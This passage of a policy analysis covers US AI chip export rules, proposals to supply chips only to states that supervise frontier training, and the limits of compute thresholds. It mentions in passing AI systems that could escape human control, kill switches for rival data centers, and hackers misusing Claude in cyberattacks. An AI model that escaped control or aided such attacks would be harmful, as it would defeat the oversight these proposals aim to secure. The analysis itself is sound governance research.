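The draft rule's conditions depended more on the size of an order than on the buyer's country. Press accounts described thresholds at about 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government, according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Orders of 200,000 or more might have required the buyer's country to invest in American data centers or give security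 guarantees.

| Order | Equivalent in H100s | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 200,000 GB300s | 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days |

These conversions again assume 40 percent utilization and count each GB300 as one processor. The lower step roughly separates buyers that would struggle to train a frontier model from those that might manage a smaller one. The upper step is far above what is needed to reach the thresholds in current law, so it makes more sense as the size at which a sale would interest two governments.

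The word "or" in the condition for the largest orders is troubling because, if the final rule had kept it, a country might have been able to invest in American data centers instead of giving security guarantees. Such investment may strengthen the US relative to its rivals, but it doesn't stop chips in other countries from reaching China.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13. The Office of Management and Budget posted only that the review had ended and the measure had been withdrawn, and an administration official said it had never been more than a draft. A former official cited in Freifeld (2026) thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to achieve global AI dominance and deal with national security concerns. That is plausible, because a worldwide license requirement would have slowed the sales the administration wanted to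 promote, but no one has publicly confirmed it.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. A consortium of companies proposes a package that includes chips, data services, models, applications and measures to keep the models secure. If the Commerce Department selects the package, the government can support it with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

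The department invited proposals from such consortia on March 16, 2026, three days after it withdrew its draft rule. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a "dual-track" strategy, in which the US tightens access to chips through tiered reviews while exporting its technology and security standards as a package. When this analysis appeared on March 24, the department had already withdrawn the draft that would have created the tiered reviews, which left mainly the sales program.

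The program places its obligations on the American sellers, who have to include every layer of technology and obey existing export controls. Foreign customers still need any license that the chips would otherwise require. But the customer becomes dependent on American suppliers, which would give Washington some influence later. If the package includes a ready-made American model, the customer may also have less reason to train its own.

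### What the conditions are for

The known conditions of these programs fall into three groups, and none is about the safety of the models trained on the chips.

| Program | Preventing diversion and misuse | Protecting model weights | Commercial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center program, October 2024 | Customer lists, access bans, reports every six months, on-site reviews, government assurances | General site and computer security | None |
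| Universal and national status, January 2025 | Similar, with limits on location or quantity | Detailed storage standards; permission to train closed models above 10^26 outside allied countries | None |
| Gulf agreements, 2025 | Security and reporting requirements; UAE promise to align its rules | No details public | UAE investment in American data centers; Saudi pledge alongside |
| UAE status, July 2026 | Only approved companies qualify | None reported | Existing trade and investment cited as reasons |
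| American AI Exports Program | Existing export controls | Security measures in each package | Foreign sales of American technology |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Government assurances or security guarantees | None reported | Investment in American data centers for the largest orders |

The requirement for permission to train above 10^26 operations comes closest to a safety condition, because it depends on the size of a training run. But the rule did not require officials to ask for safety tests. The ban on weapons programs also differs from a safety condition. It forbids an operator to help someone design a pathogen, but it does not require anyone to check whether a model trained at the site could later help a customer do so.

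### Could such programs carry safety conditions?

The 2024 program would need few changes. An operator already has to tell the Bureau how its customers use its computing power, and the Bureau can write new conditions into an approval letter. A new condition could require notice before any customer starts a training run above 10^26 operations, and tests for dangerous abilities before the finished weights leave the site. Tests for whether a model makes it easier to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would fit the program well, because its conditions are meant to address national security risks and the Bureau warned of this danger in its reasons for the program. Tests for whether a model might escape human control would be harder to justify under export law, though officials could argue that such a model also threatens national security.

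The operator usually isn't the developer, so it would have to put these duties into its contracts and turn away customers that refused them. Reports every six months would also come too late. G42 could use its 35,000 GB300s to finish a run of 10^26 operations and release the model months before the next report was due. Requiring a separate notice for each large run would solve this, and the 2024 cloud proposal already included such a requirement.

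Keeping the conditions in force would be much harder. The 2024 rule releases an operator from conditions on particular chips if those chips no longer need a license for the operator's location. If G42 had held validated status with a duty to test large models, that duty could have ended in July 2026, when the US rewarded the UAE for its help against Iran, even though the models would have been just as dangerous. Any safety condition that depends on a license requirement can lapse this way, because diplomats can remove the requirement for unrelated reasons.

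The conditions would also not apply to developers that don't need approval, such as an American company in Texas, so a buyer in Riyadh would have reason to see the tests as a burden on foreigners. Withdrawing the buyer's trusted status would stop future deliveries, but the buyer would keep the chips it already had.

Safety conditions would be most practical for the very large orders in the March draft. Few buyers want 200,000 GB300s, their governments would be negotiating with Washington anyway, and a few weeks' delay for testing would cost little compared with the data center. But these sales could also bring the US the most investment, so its negotiators would be under the greatest pressure to drop the conditions.

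## Proposals to trade chips for training safeguards

None of the known conditions in the US chip deals concerns the safety of models trained on the chips. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed supplying advanced chips only to countries that supervise their large training runs and let outsiders check their work. Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear policy.

### The nuclear bargain

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953 proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968.

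Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the US, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to help other countries get them and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, and they face fewer nuclear rivals as a result of the treaty. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. In exchange, it gets a recognized right to civilian nuclear power, better access to foreign equipment and fuel, and some assurance that its neighbors are not building a bomb.

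Under Article III of the treaty, members may export nuclear material, and the equipment for processing it, only if the IAEA can check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Belfield wants a similar rule for advanced chips.

Most countries have kept to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a few such exceptions would be unacceptable for AI, because a single superintelligent system could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

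Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. But the same H100s can run a hospital's software and later train a dangerous model. O'Keefe (2024) also warns in *Chips for Peace* that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would need to know what people do with the chips as well as where they are.

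### Coalitions that admit compliant states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country could qualify for chips by requiring licenses for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centers. A licensed data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, and it would have to account for all the AI chips it bought. National regulators would supervise the companies, and the organization would audit whether the regulators enforced the rules. It could monitor companies directly in small countries without enough experts.

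Members could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries and refuse to buy products those countries make with AI. Even a country that makes its own chips would lose customers under the import ban. Trager and colleagues take this idea partly from aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and if US officials find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar its airlines from flying to the US.

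International agreements often fail because each member would rather let others punish violations. The proposal tries to solve this by certifying only countries that have written the trade restrictions into their own law, so that enforcement would happen by default unless a member acted to stop it. But if a few large markets left, the others might abandon the scheme too. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what military laboratories train.

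O'Keefe wants the US and its democratic allies to start the coalition, because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most countries willing to follow the rules could join, although O'Keefe leaves open whether that includes non-democracies. Members would get chips and cloud computing. Poorer members would also get a share of AI's benefits, such as subsidized use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. These benefits matter because a country with no plans to train a frontier model gains little from the right to buy 100,000 chips but would still have to pay for a regulator.

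In return, members would make developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, and would monitor the largest users of cloud computing. A central organization could send inspectors, members could review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier hardware and software.

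Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would restrict only large quantities of the most advanced chips, which make up less than 1 in 400,000 chips. To qualify, a country would have to track these chips and regulate frontier training to the standards of an International AI Agency. The agency would rely at first on published documents and remote monitoring, and perhaps later on inspections of the largest data centers. A country that failed could reapply after fixing the problem. The agreement would need the active support of only a few governments, because the main suppliers are in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

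Belfield expects the agency to start without China, because China objects to US export controls and Western countries fear espionage. All three proposals could start this way, which would make them easier to launch, but Chinese training runs would remain unsupervised until China joined. China has about 15 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, second only to the US, according to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026).

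### The US and China as joint founders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that if the US alone stopped advancing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the US and China to found a coalition and bring in everyone else.

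Members could keep using existing AI models and the chips that run them, but would give up large training runs and some kinds of AI research. Within 120 days, each country would have to register all but its smallest clusters and move them to declared sites. A technical body would approve every transfer of AI chips. Before a medium-sized training run could start, inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve it in writing at the site. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project.

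Access to chips would be a weaker incentive to join this agreement than to join the proposed coalitions, because no member could use the chips to train a frontier model. The main benefit of joining is protection from a superintelligence that someone else might build. The US would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a less restrictive deal called Plan A. The US and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that training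 would stop everywhere while they negotiated. Afterward, companies could train new models up to a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time.

Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that the verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. Other countries that joined would accept little say over the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to AI models and a share of the wealth. Chip factories would supply only licensed customers, so a country that stayed out would get no new chips.

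Plan A also includes measures in case the deal collapses. Each government could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or the two could build their new data centers in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Mongolia as a possible site for American data centers and Canada for Chinese ones.

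| Proposal | Who is offered chips | What they accept | Who checks | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certified countries | Licenses for frontier models, developers and data centers | International organization audits national regulators | No chips; members may also ban their AI products |
| O'Keefe | US, allies and most willing countries | Safety rules, security and export controls | International experts, other members, intelligence services | No frontier chips, cloud computing or high-risk models |
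| Belfield | Countries that the agency certifies | Frontier regulation and chip tracking | International AI Agency | No large quantities of the best chips |
| Scher and colleagues | All members, mainly to run existing models | Ban on large training runs, registered clusters, research limits | Technical body, plus the US and China separately | Export controls, sanctions, possible disruption |
| AI Futures Project | US and China first, then others | Audited data centers and a shared ceiling on capabilities | The US and China audit each other; others join later | No new chips |

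### From alliance to compliance

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of US allies. The five proposals would instead sort countries mainly by how they supervise AI training. Malaysia could earn a steady supply of chips by licensing its data centers and passing an audit. Japanese companies can now buy chips for use at home without a license, but Japan could lose its supply by refusing an audit. The US might have trouble passing an audit, since its training-compute thresholds are in state laws and President Trump revoked the federal reporting order.

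Alliances would still affect who can buy chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. An important ally that failed its AI audit could hope for an exemption like the one India received in nuclear trade. In 2008, after US lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

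### When a state would comply

Suppose a country can either buy foreign chips and accept safeguards, or refuse and make its own chips. As many of the best foreign chips as it wants would be worth 100 a year to the country, in any unit. The safeguards cost it 20, through inspections, delays and training runs it has to give up. A domestic chip industry costs 10 a year in subsidies and provides a fraction *q* of the value of the foreign chips. Then:

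value of complying = 100 − 20 = 80

value of building = 100*q* − 10

The country does better by complying as long as *q* is below 0.9. If there is also a 30 percent chance each year that the supplier cuts the country off for unrelated reasons, complying is worth only 70 − 20 = 50 on average, and building is better once *q* exceeds 0.6.

| Domestic chips' share of the value (*q*) | Building | Complying, reliable supplier | Complying, 30 percent risk of a cutoff |
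|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 85 | 80 | 50 |

The country could also comply and keep a domestic industry as insurance. With a reliable supplier, this insurance wastes 10 a year. With a 30 percent risk of a cutoff and *q* at 0.5, doing both is worth 70 + 15 − 20 − 10 = 55, more than either choice alone. An unreliable supplier gives even a compliant customer a reason to develop its own chips. As those chips improve, leaving the agreement becomes more attractive.

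The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would make leaving less attractive. If a country that built its own chips lost 25 a year in sales because of the ban, building them would be worth at most 65, even if they were as good as foreign chips.

A country as important as China may have another reason to comply, because dangerous training elsewhere might stop only if it takes part. If China valued stopping that training at 30 a year, complying with a reliable agreement would be worth 110, compared with at most 90 for building. A small country would get the same protection whether or not it joined, so the coalition would have to attract it with chips or other benefits.

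These figures are invented, and the real value of *q* is hard to estimate. In 2024, Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was "years if not decades away". Chinese chipmakers have since largely taken over their home market, as James reported. Beijing was also limiting imports, so this doesn't prove that their chips are nearly as good as foreign ones. Still, the offer of foreign chips is probably worth less to China now than when most of these proposals appeared.

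The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that European and other middle powers could pool their computing power and probably train frontier models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up. Pooling would give them some bargaining power, but they would still depend on foreign suppliers for the next generation of chips.

### Chips that a country already has

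A supplier can stop future deliveries to a country that breaks its promises, but it can't easily take back the chips it has sold. Belfield responds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they fall behind newer ones within years or even months. A developer that can't buy the next generation soon stops being competitive.

This answer works well for keeping a rival behind but less well for preventing a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A country that left an agreement with 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations about every two months. After two years of such progress, each run would achieve what takes 9 × 10^26 operations today. The country could therefore train more dangerous models even as its chips became less competitive.

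Both joint-founder proposals would try to slow this progress. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objects that Plan A still lets researchers share new ideas, which the critic considers the main source of progress. A project member replies that restricting what researchers can tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

A coalition could also keep more control over what it provides by offering access to models on its own servers. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it received as a benefit, so the benefits should lose their value if it defects. Remote access would lose its value because the provider can switch it off. For the same reason, a government that worries about depending on foreigners would probably prefer chips.

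### Smuggling and rival chip industries

Refusing to sell chips to a country gives it a reason to make or smuggle them. Belfield accepts this but replies that export controls already create the same incentive, and that an agreement would at least offer a legal way to get chips. That is true for China, but new conditions would give a country that can now buy chips without a license, such as Switzerland, a reason to seek other sources.

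Gomes argues that restrictions push demand toward smugglers, foreign clouds and less regulated suppliers unless people have a supervised alternative. One of his examples is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $40,000 each, that is some 4,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization, they would need about ten weeks to perform 10^25 operations, so they would not bring a rival close to the frontier. But they would exceed the limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues in only about a week. A coalition that wants only to stay ahead can therefore tolerate much more smuggling than one that wants to ban large training runs.

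Gomes writes mainly about open-weight models and recommends monitored cloud services with subsidized access as one alternative. Offering chips in exchange for safeguards might work similarly, but no government has tried it, so there is no direct evidence that it would reduce smuggling.

### Suppliers that change their terms

A country might spend years building a regulator to meet a supplier's conditions and then find that the conditions have changed. The Trump administration signaled that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule when the rule was less than four months old (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A government that had spent those months preparing the assurances needed for a larger chip allocation would have gained nothing.

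The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a more worrying precedent. Iran accepted strict inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. In 2018 the US withdrew and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments.

O'Keefe suggests that allies adopt formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". This could work if several suppliers had to agree before cutting off a customer. It would be less effective against the US, which can apply its own export law to many chips made abroad. In the joint-founder proposals, China could resist a change the US wanted, but smaller members would have little protection if the two governments agreed to change the rules.

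### Who settles disputes

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A covers how the US and China would watch and punish each other, but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 toward AI that continues to learn after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

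The essay argues that a treaty should limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. The gap is more serious because each side could cripple the other's data centers. Warnings of dangerous AI might come from experts who disagree with one another, whereas radar can detect a nuclear missile launch. A government could also use its kill switch for an unrelated reason, for example if it depended less on AI than its rival and expected to gain from destroying both countries' chips.

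A reply from the Plan A side says the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. It argues that openness about research, backed by the threat of destroying chips, would still be better than the current situation. Even if that is right, the reply doesn't explain why either government would agree to such a threat before knowing how the two would resolve disputes.

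Scher and colleagues provide a procedure for changing training limits. The US and China start as the only members of an executive council, which makes new decisions by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of a technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction, even if better algorithms had made the existing limit too high.

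Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats in a wider coalition for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also consider weighted voting. Both would give powerful countries a reason to join but would somewhat reduce the organization's legitimacy among other countries.

### Whether China would agree

Unlike the coalition proposals, the joint-founder proposals can't start without China. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept Plan A because it is behind in the AI race, so a forced tie would be an improvement. China may also share American fears about losing control of AI.

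The critical essay, *Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China's leaders think they are losing. It puts the US lead in AI models at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. Plan A's supporters concede that China would have less reason to sign if its leaders don't think they are losing, but add that the US would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

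Friedman thinks the terms are the greater problem. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Any deal meant to serve both denial and risk reduction would face the same problem.

Rivalry alone does not rule out an agreement. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the US and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while they signed arms control agreements. However, the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, and Trager and colleagues expect the leading AI powers' interests to diverge more.

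Recent official actions do not suggest that the US or Chinese government is preparing to trade chips for safeguards. Trump and Xi's one-year truce on tariffs and rare earths, agreed in October 2025, left US chip controls untouched (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*). The January 2026 US rule on H200 sales to China does not require safety tests. The Chinese government limits its own companies' chip imports, so it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors just to get more chips.

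The US has had more success recruiting other partners. Israel and Qatar joined a US-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Such a group could become the core of a coalition like O'Keefe's if its members also agreed to supervise large training runs.

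## Whether one compute threshold can mark both military and catastrophic danger

Most proposals to trade chips for safeguards use a compute threshold, measured in operations, to decide which training runs need supervision. For one threshold to serve both denial and risk reduction, it would have to catch most of the models relevant to each danger and few relevant to neither. The table gives an invented example of each mistake that a threshold of 10^26 operations could produce.

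| Danger | Missed: dangerous, but below the threshold | Wrongly caught: above the threshold, but not dangerous in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Military | A small model that guides drones to tanks | A very large model that makes animated films |
| Catastrophic | A small model, distilled from a larger one, that can help design a pathogen | A very large model that forecasts the weather for an air force |

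A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. A single threshold can work well for both military and catastrophic danger only if nearly all models that pose either danger take more compute to train than most harmless models do.

### Military systems that need little training

Many military systems fail this condition by a wide margin. According to *The LLM Mirage*, the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones that is roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. By that ratio, the Orin has a total processing performance of about 1,100, below the 1,600 at which US controls on data center chips start.

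Training a model to find vehicles in photographs takes little compute. Suppose the model needs 10^10 operations to examine one image and three times as many to learn from it. Going through a million images a hundred times would take 3 × 10^18 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about two hours. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover many student projects.

The same method works against ships. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The scarce input is labeled pictures of those ships, which compute thresholds don't restrict.

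Intelligence analysts also used AI before anyone had built very large models. In 2017, when nobody had trained a model with 10^24 operations, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which picks out objects in drone footage. Armies can also adapt models that others publish. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool for processing intelligence from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Meta trained its first two models of that size on one and two trillion tokens, so training the base model took about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in American state laws. It is unclear whether the army used the tool.

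Cyber operations are the strongest argument for a high compute threshold with a military purpose, because finding and exploiting software flaws draws on general programming ability. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about thirty organizations. It said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and a few of the attacks succeeded.

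Military and catastrophic dangers overlap here, since a model that is very good at breaking into computers could help an army, a terrorist group or an AI system that has escaped human control. But the hackers used an American model, Claude, instead of training their own, so neither a chip embargo nor a limit on their training would have stopped them. A threshold could have helped only by identifying Claude as a model that needs protection against misuse.

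### The argument of *The LLM Mirage*

Because some military systems are small, *The LLM Mirage* concludes that officials are wrong to treat training compute as the main measure of danger. It also argues that the US government never defined what counts as turning AI into a weapon. Without a definition, nobody had to show that a looser threshold was safe, so security debates became negotiations over industry interests. For example, the Trump administration's stated reasons for ending the Diffusion Rule did not address the weapons risks the rule was meant to limit.

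The argument is convincing about the models that thresholds miss, but some of its other evidence supports a different conclusion. That evidence includes DeepSeek-R1, cited as a leading model that a Chinese company trained on chips that complied with export controls. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk but about a million times the compute in the vehicle-finding example. R1 suggests that a threshold of 10^25 is too high for some purposes, but not that compute is unimportant for general-purpose models.

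The proposed definition of weaponization is also very broad. It covers any AI system that someone intentionally uses, or could immediately use, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict". Good translation software could qualify. Officials would still have to decide which systems matter, and the paper recommends that they use regularly updated capability tests. Such tests would be useful, but they probably would not have saved the Diffusion Rule, because an administration that wanted to sell more chips could have disputed the results as easily as it dismissed a compute threshold.

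### Frontier models trained with under 10^26 operations

A compute threshold rests on a more reasonable assumption for catastrophic danger than for military danger. A model probably has to be broadly capable before it can evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon, and broad capability has usually taken a lot of compute.

Figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, weaken this assumption. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether it also includes the compute used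 to generate synthetic training data, which the EU usually counts.

Most of these models therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company that has trained a larger model still counts as a frontier developer in California, but the state doesn't require a transparency report for a new model below the threshold, however capable it is.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 may still cover most of the year's Claude models. If the EU had raised it to 10^26, as a study for the Commission reportedly recommended, most of them would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk. Anthropic has asked lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. The disclosure therefore supports a policy Anthropic advocates, although that policy would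 subject more of its models to regulation.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider replying in the backslashN thread, estimates that Anthropic's largest released models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, postponed to January 2027, might take 1.5 × 10^27. The disclosure covers only released models, and Anthropic has stronger internal ones. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from November scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still cover the most capable models but miss others that are nearly as capable.

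Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one run, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Chip controls restrict all of this work, whereas a training-compute threshold applies only to the compute that counts toward one model. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for country tiers.

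It is also a problem for treaties. backslashN notes that Plan A would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months, and a site of that size is close to the smallest that satellites can usually find.

### How quickly the required compute falls

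Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, such as better model designs and better data. These gains in algorithmic efficiency let developers train more capable models every year without exceeding a fixed threshold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute and on the quality of a developer's methods:

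capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Three generations of Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

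e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years. The table compares this with an older estimate of threefold progress and with the ninefold rate Ho and colleagues found when they looked only at models using the most efficient methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
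|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama suggest yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 suggests twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which nobody has had enough data to check.

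Even threefold progress would be a serious problem for a law that keeps the same threshold for several years. With sixfold progress, 100 H100s, few enough to fit in a shipping container, could three years from now reproduce in less than five months a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. Inspectors would have little chance of finding a site that small. This problem, like that of the chips a country already has, matters more for preventing a catastrophe than for keeping a rival behind.

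### Whether compute limits would slow better methods

Researchers need compute to develop more efficient methods, so a strict limit might slow this progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper, estimated how many operations its experiments had taken and how fast the hardware was, and checked whether the work would have fit under various limits.

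Very strict limits would still have allowed about half of the innovations, whether they capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or capped hardware at eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models now use, took only 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day.

A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to validate, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The researchers who developed ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, used a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

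Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries because they already have enough chips. Both conclusions may be too strong for the years ahead. The compute used for these experiments grew about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, the median experiment in 2028 would take 10^24 operations, and a limit near that level could slow progress more.

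The estimates also leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The count gives minor and major innovations equal weight, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Longer answers and borrowed models

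A developer can also make up for less training by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. Suppose a model is trying to write a working attack on some software, and each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent. The attacker can find a working one by trying them all.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that answers many times or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the saving must vary between tasks, since repeated attempts help less when nobody can tell which answer is right. A model can also do more when its user gives it software tools and a lasting memory, without any change to its training.

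Reusing a model has a similar effect. The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama benefited from about 10^23 operations that Meta had already run. A regulator who looked only at the researchers' own chips would have seen a much smaller project. Chip controls still offer some protection against users who need a lot of computation for every answer, but they can't remove a published model from a rival's computers.

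### Two thresholds, capability tests and company-level rules

Governments could set a separate threshold for each danger, much as Executive Order 14110 set a lower one for biological models. They could then lower the threshold for catastrophic risk as efficiency improved without changing who may buy chips. But a military threshold that caught targeting models would have to be around 10^18 operations, which is far too low to enforce. Export officials would do better to ask who the user is, what the system is for and how much total computing power the user has.

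Tests of what a model can do identify danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and better training methods don't make them obsolete. A regulator could test whether a model helps novices with biological weapons, and a defense ministry could test whether it can break into military networks. But most tests come after training, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. An army also has no reason to submit its own models to a foreign examiner.

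Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies looks better after Anthropic's disclosure. A trigger based on total spending on AI research would cover Anthropic however little compute it used for each model, including models it never released. Regulators could then examine how a company works as well as its finished products. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Company-level rules would still miss a small startup with an unusually efficient method, and they are a poor fit for a military laboratory.

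### Perplexity as a limit

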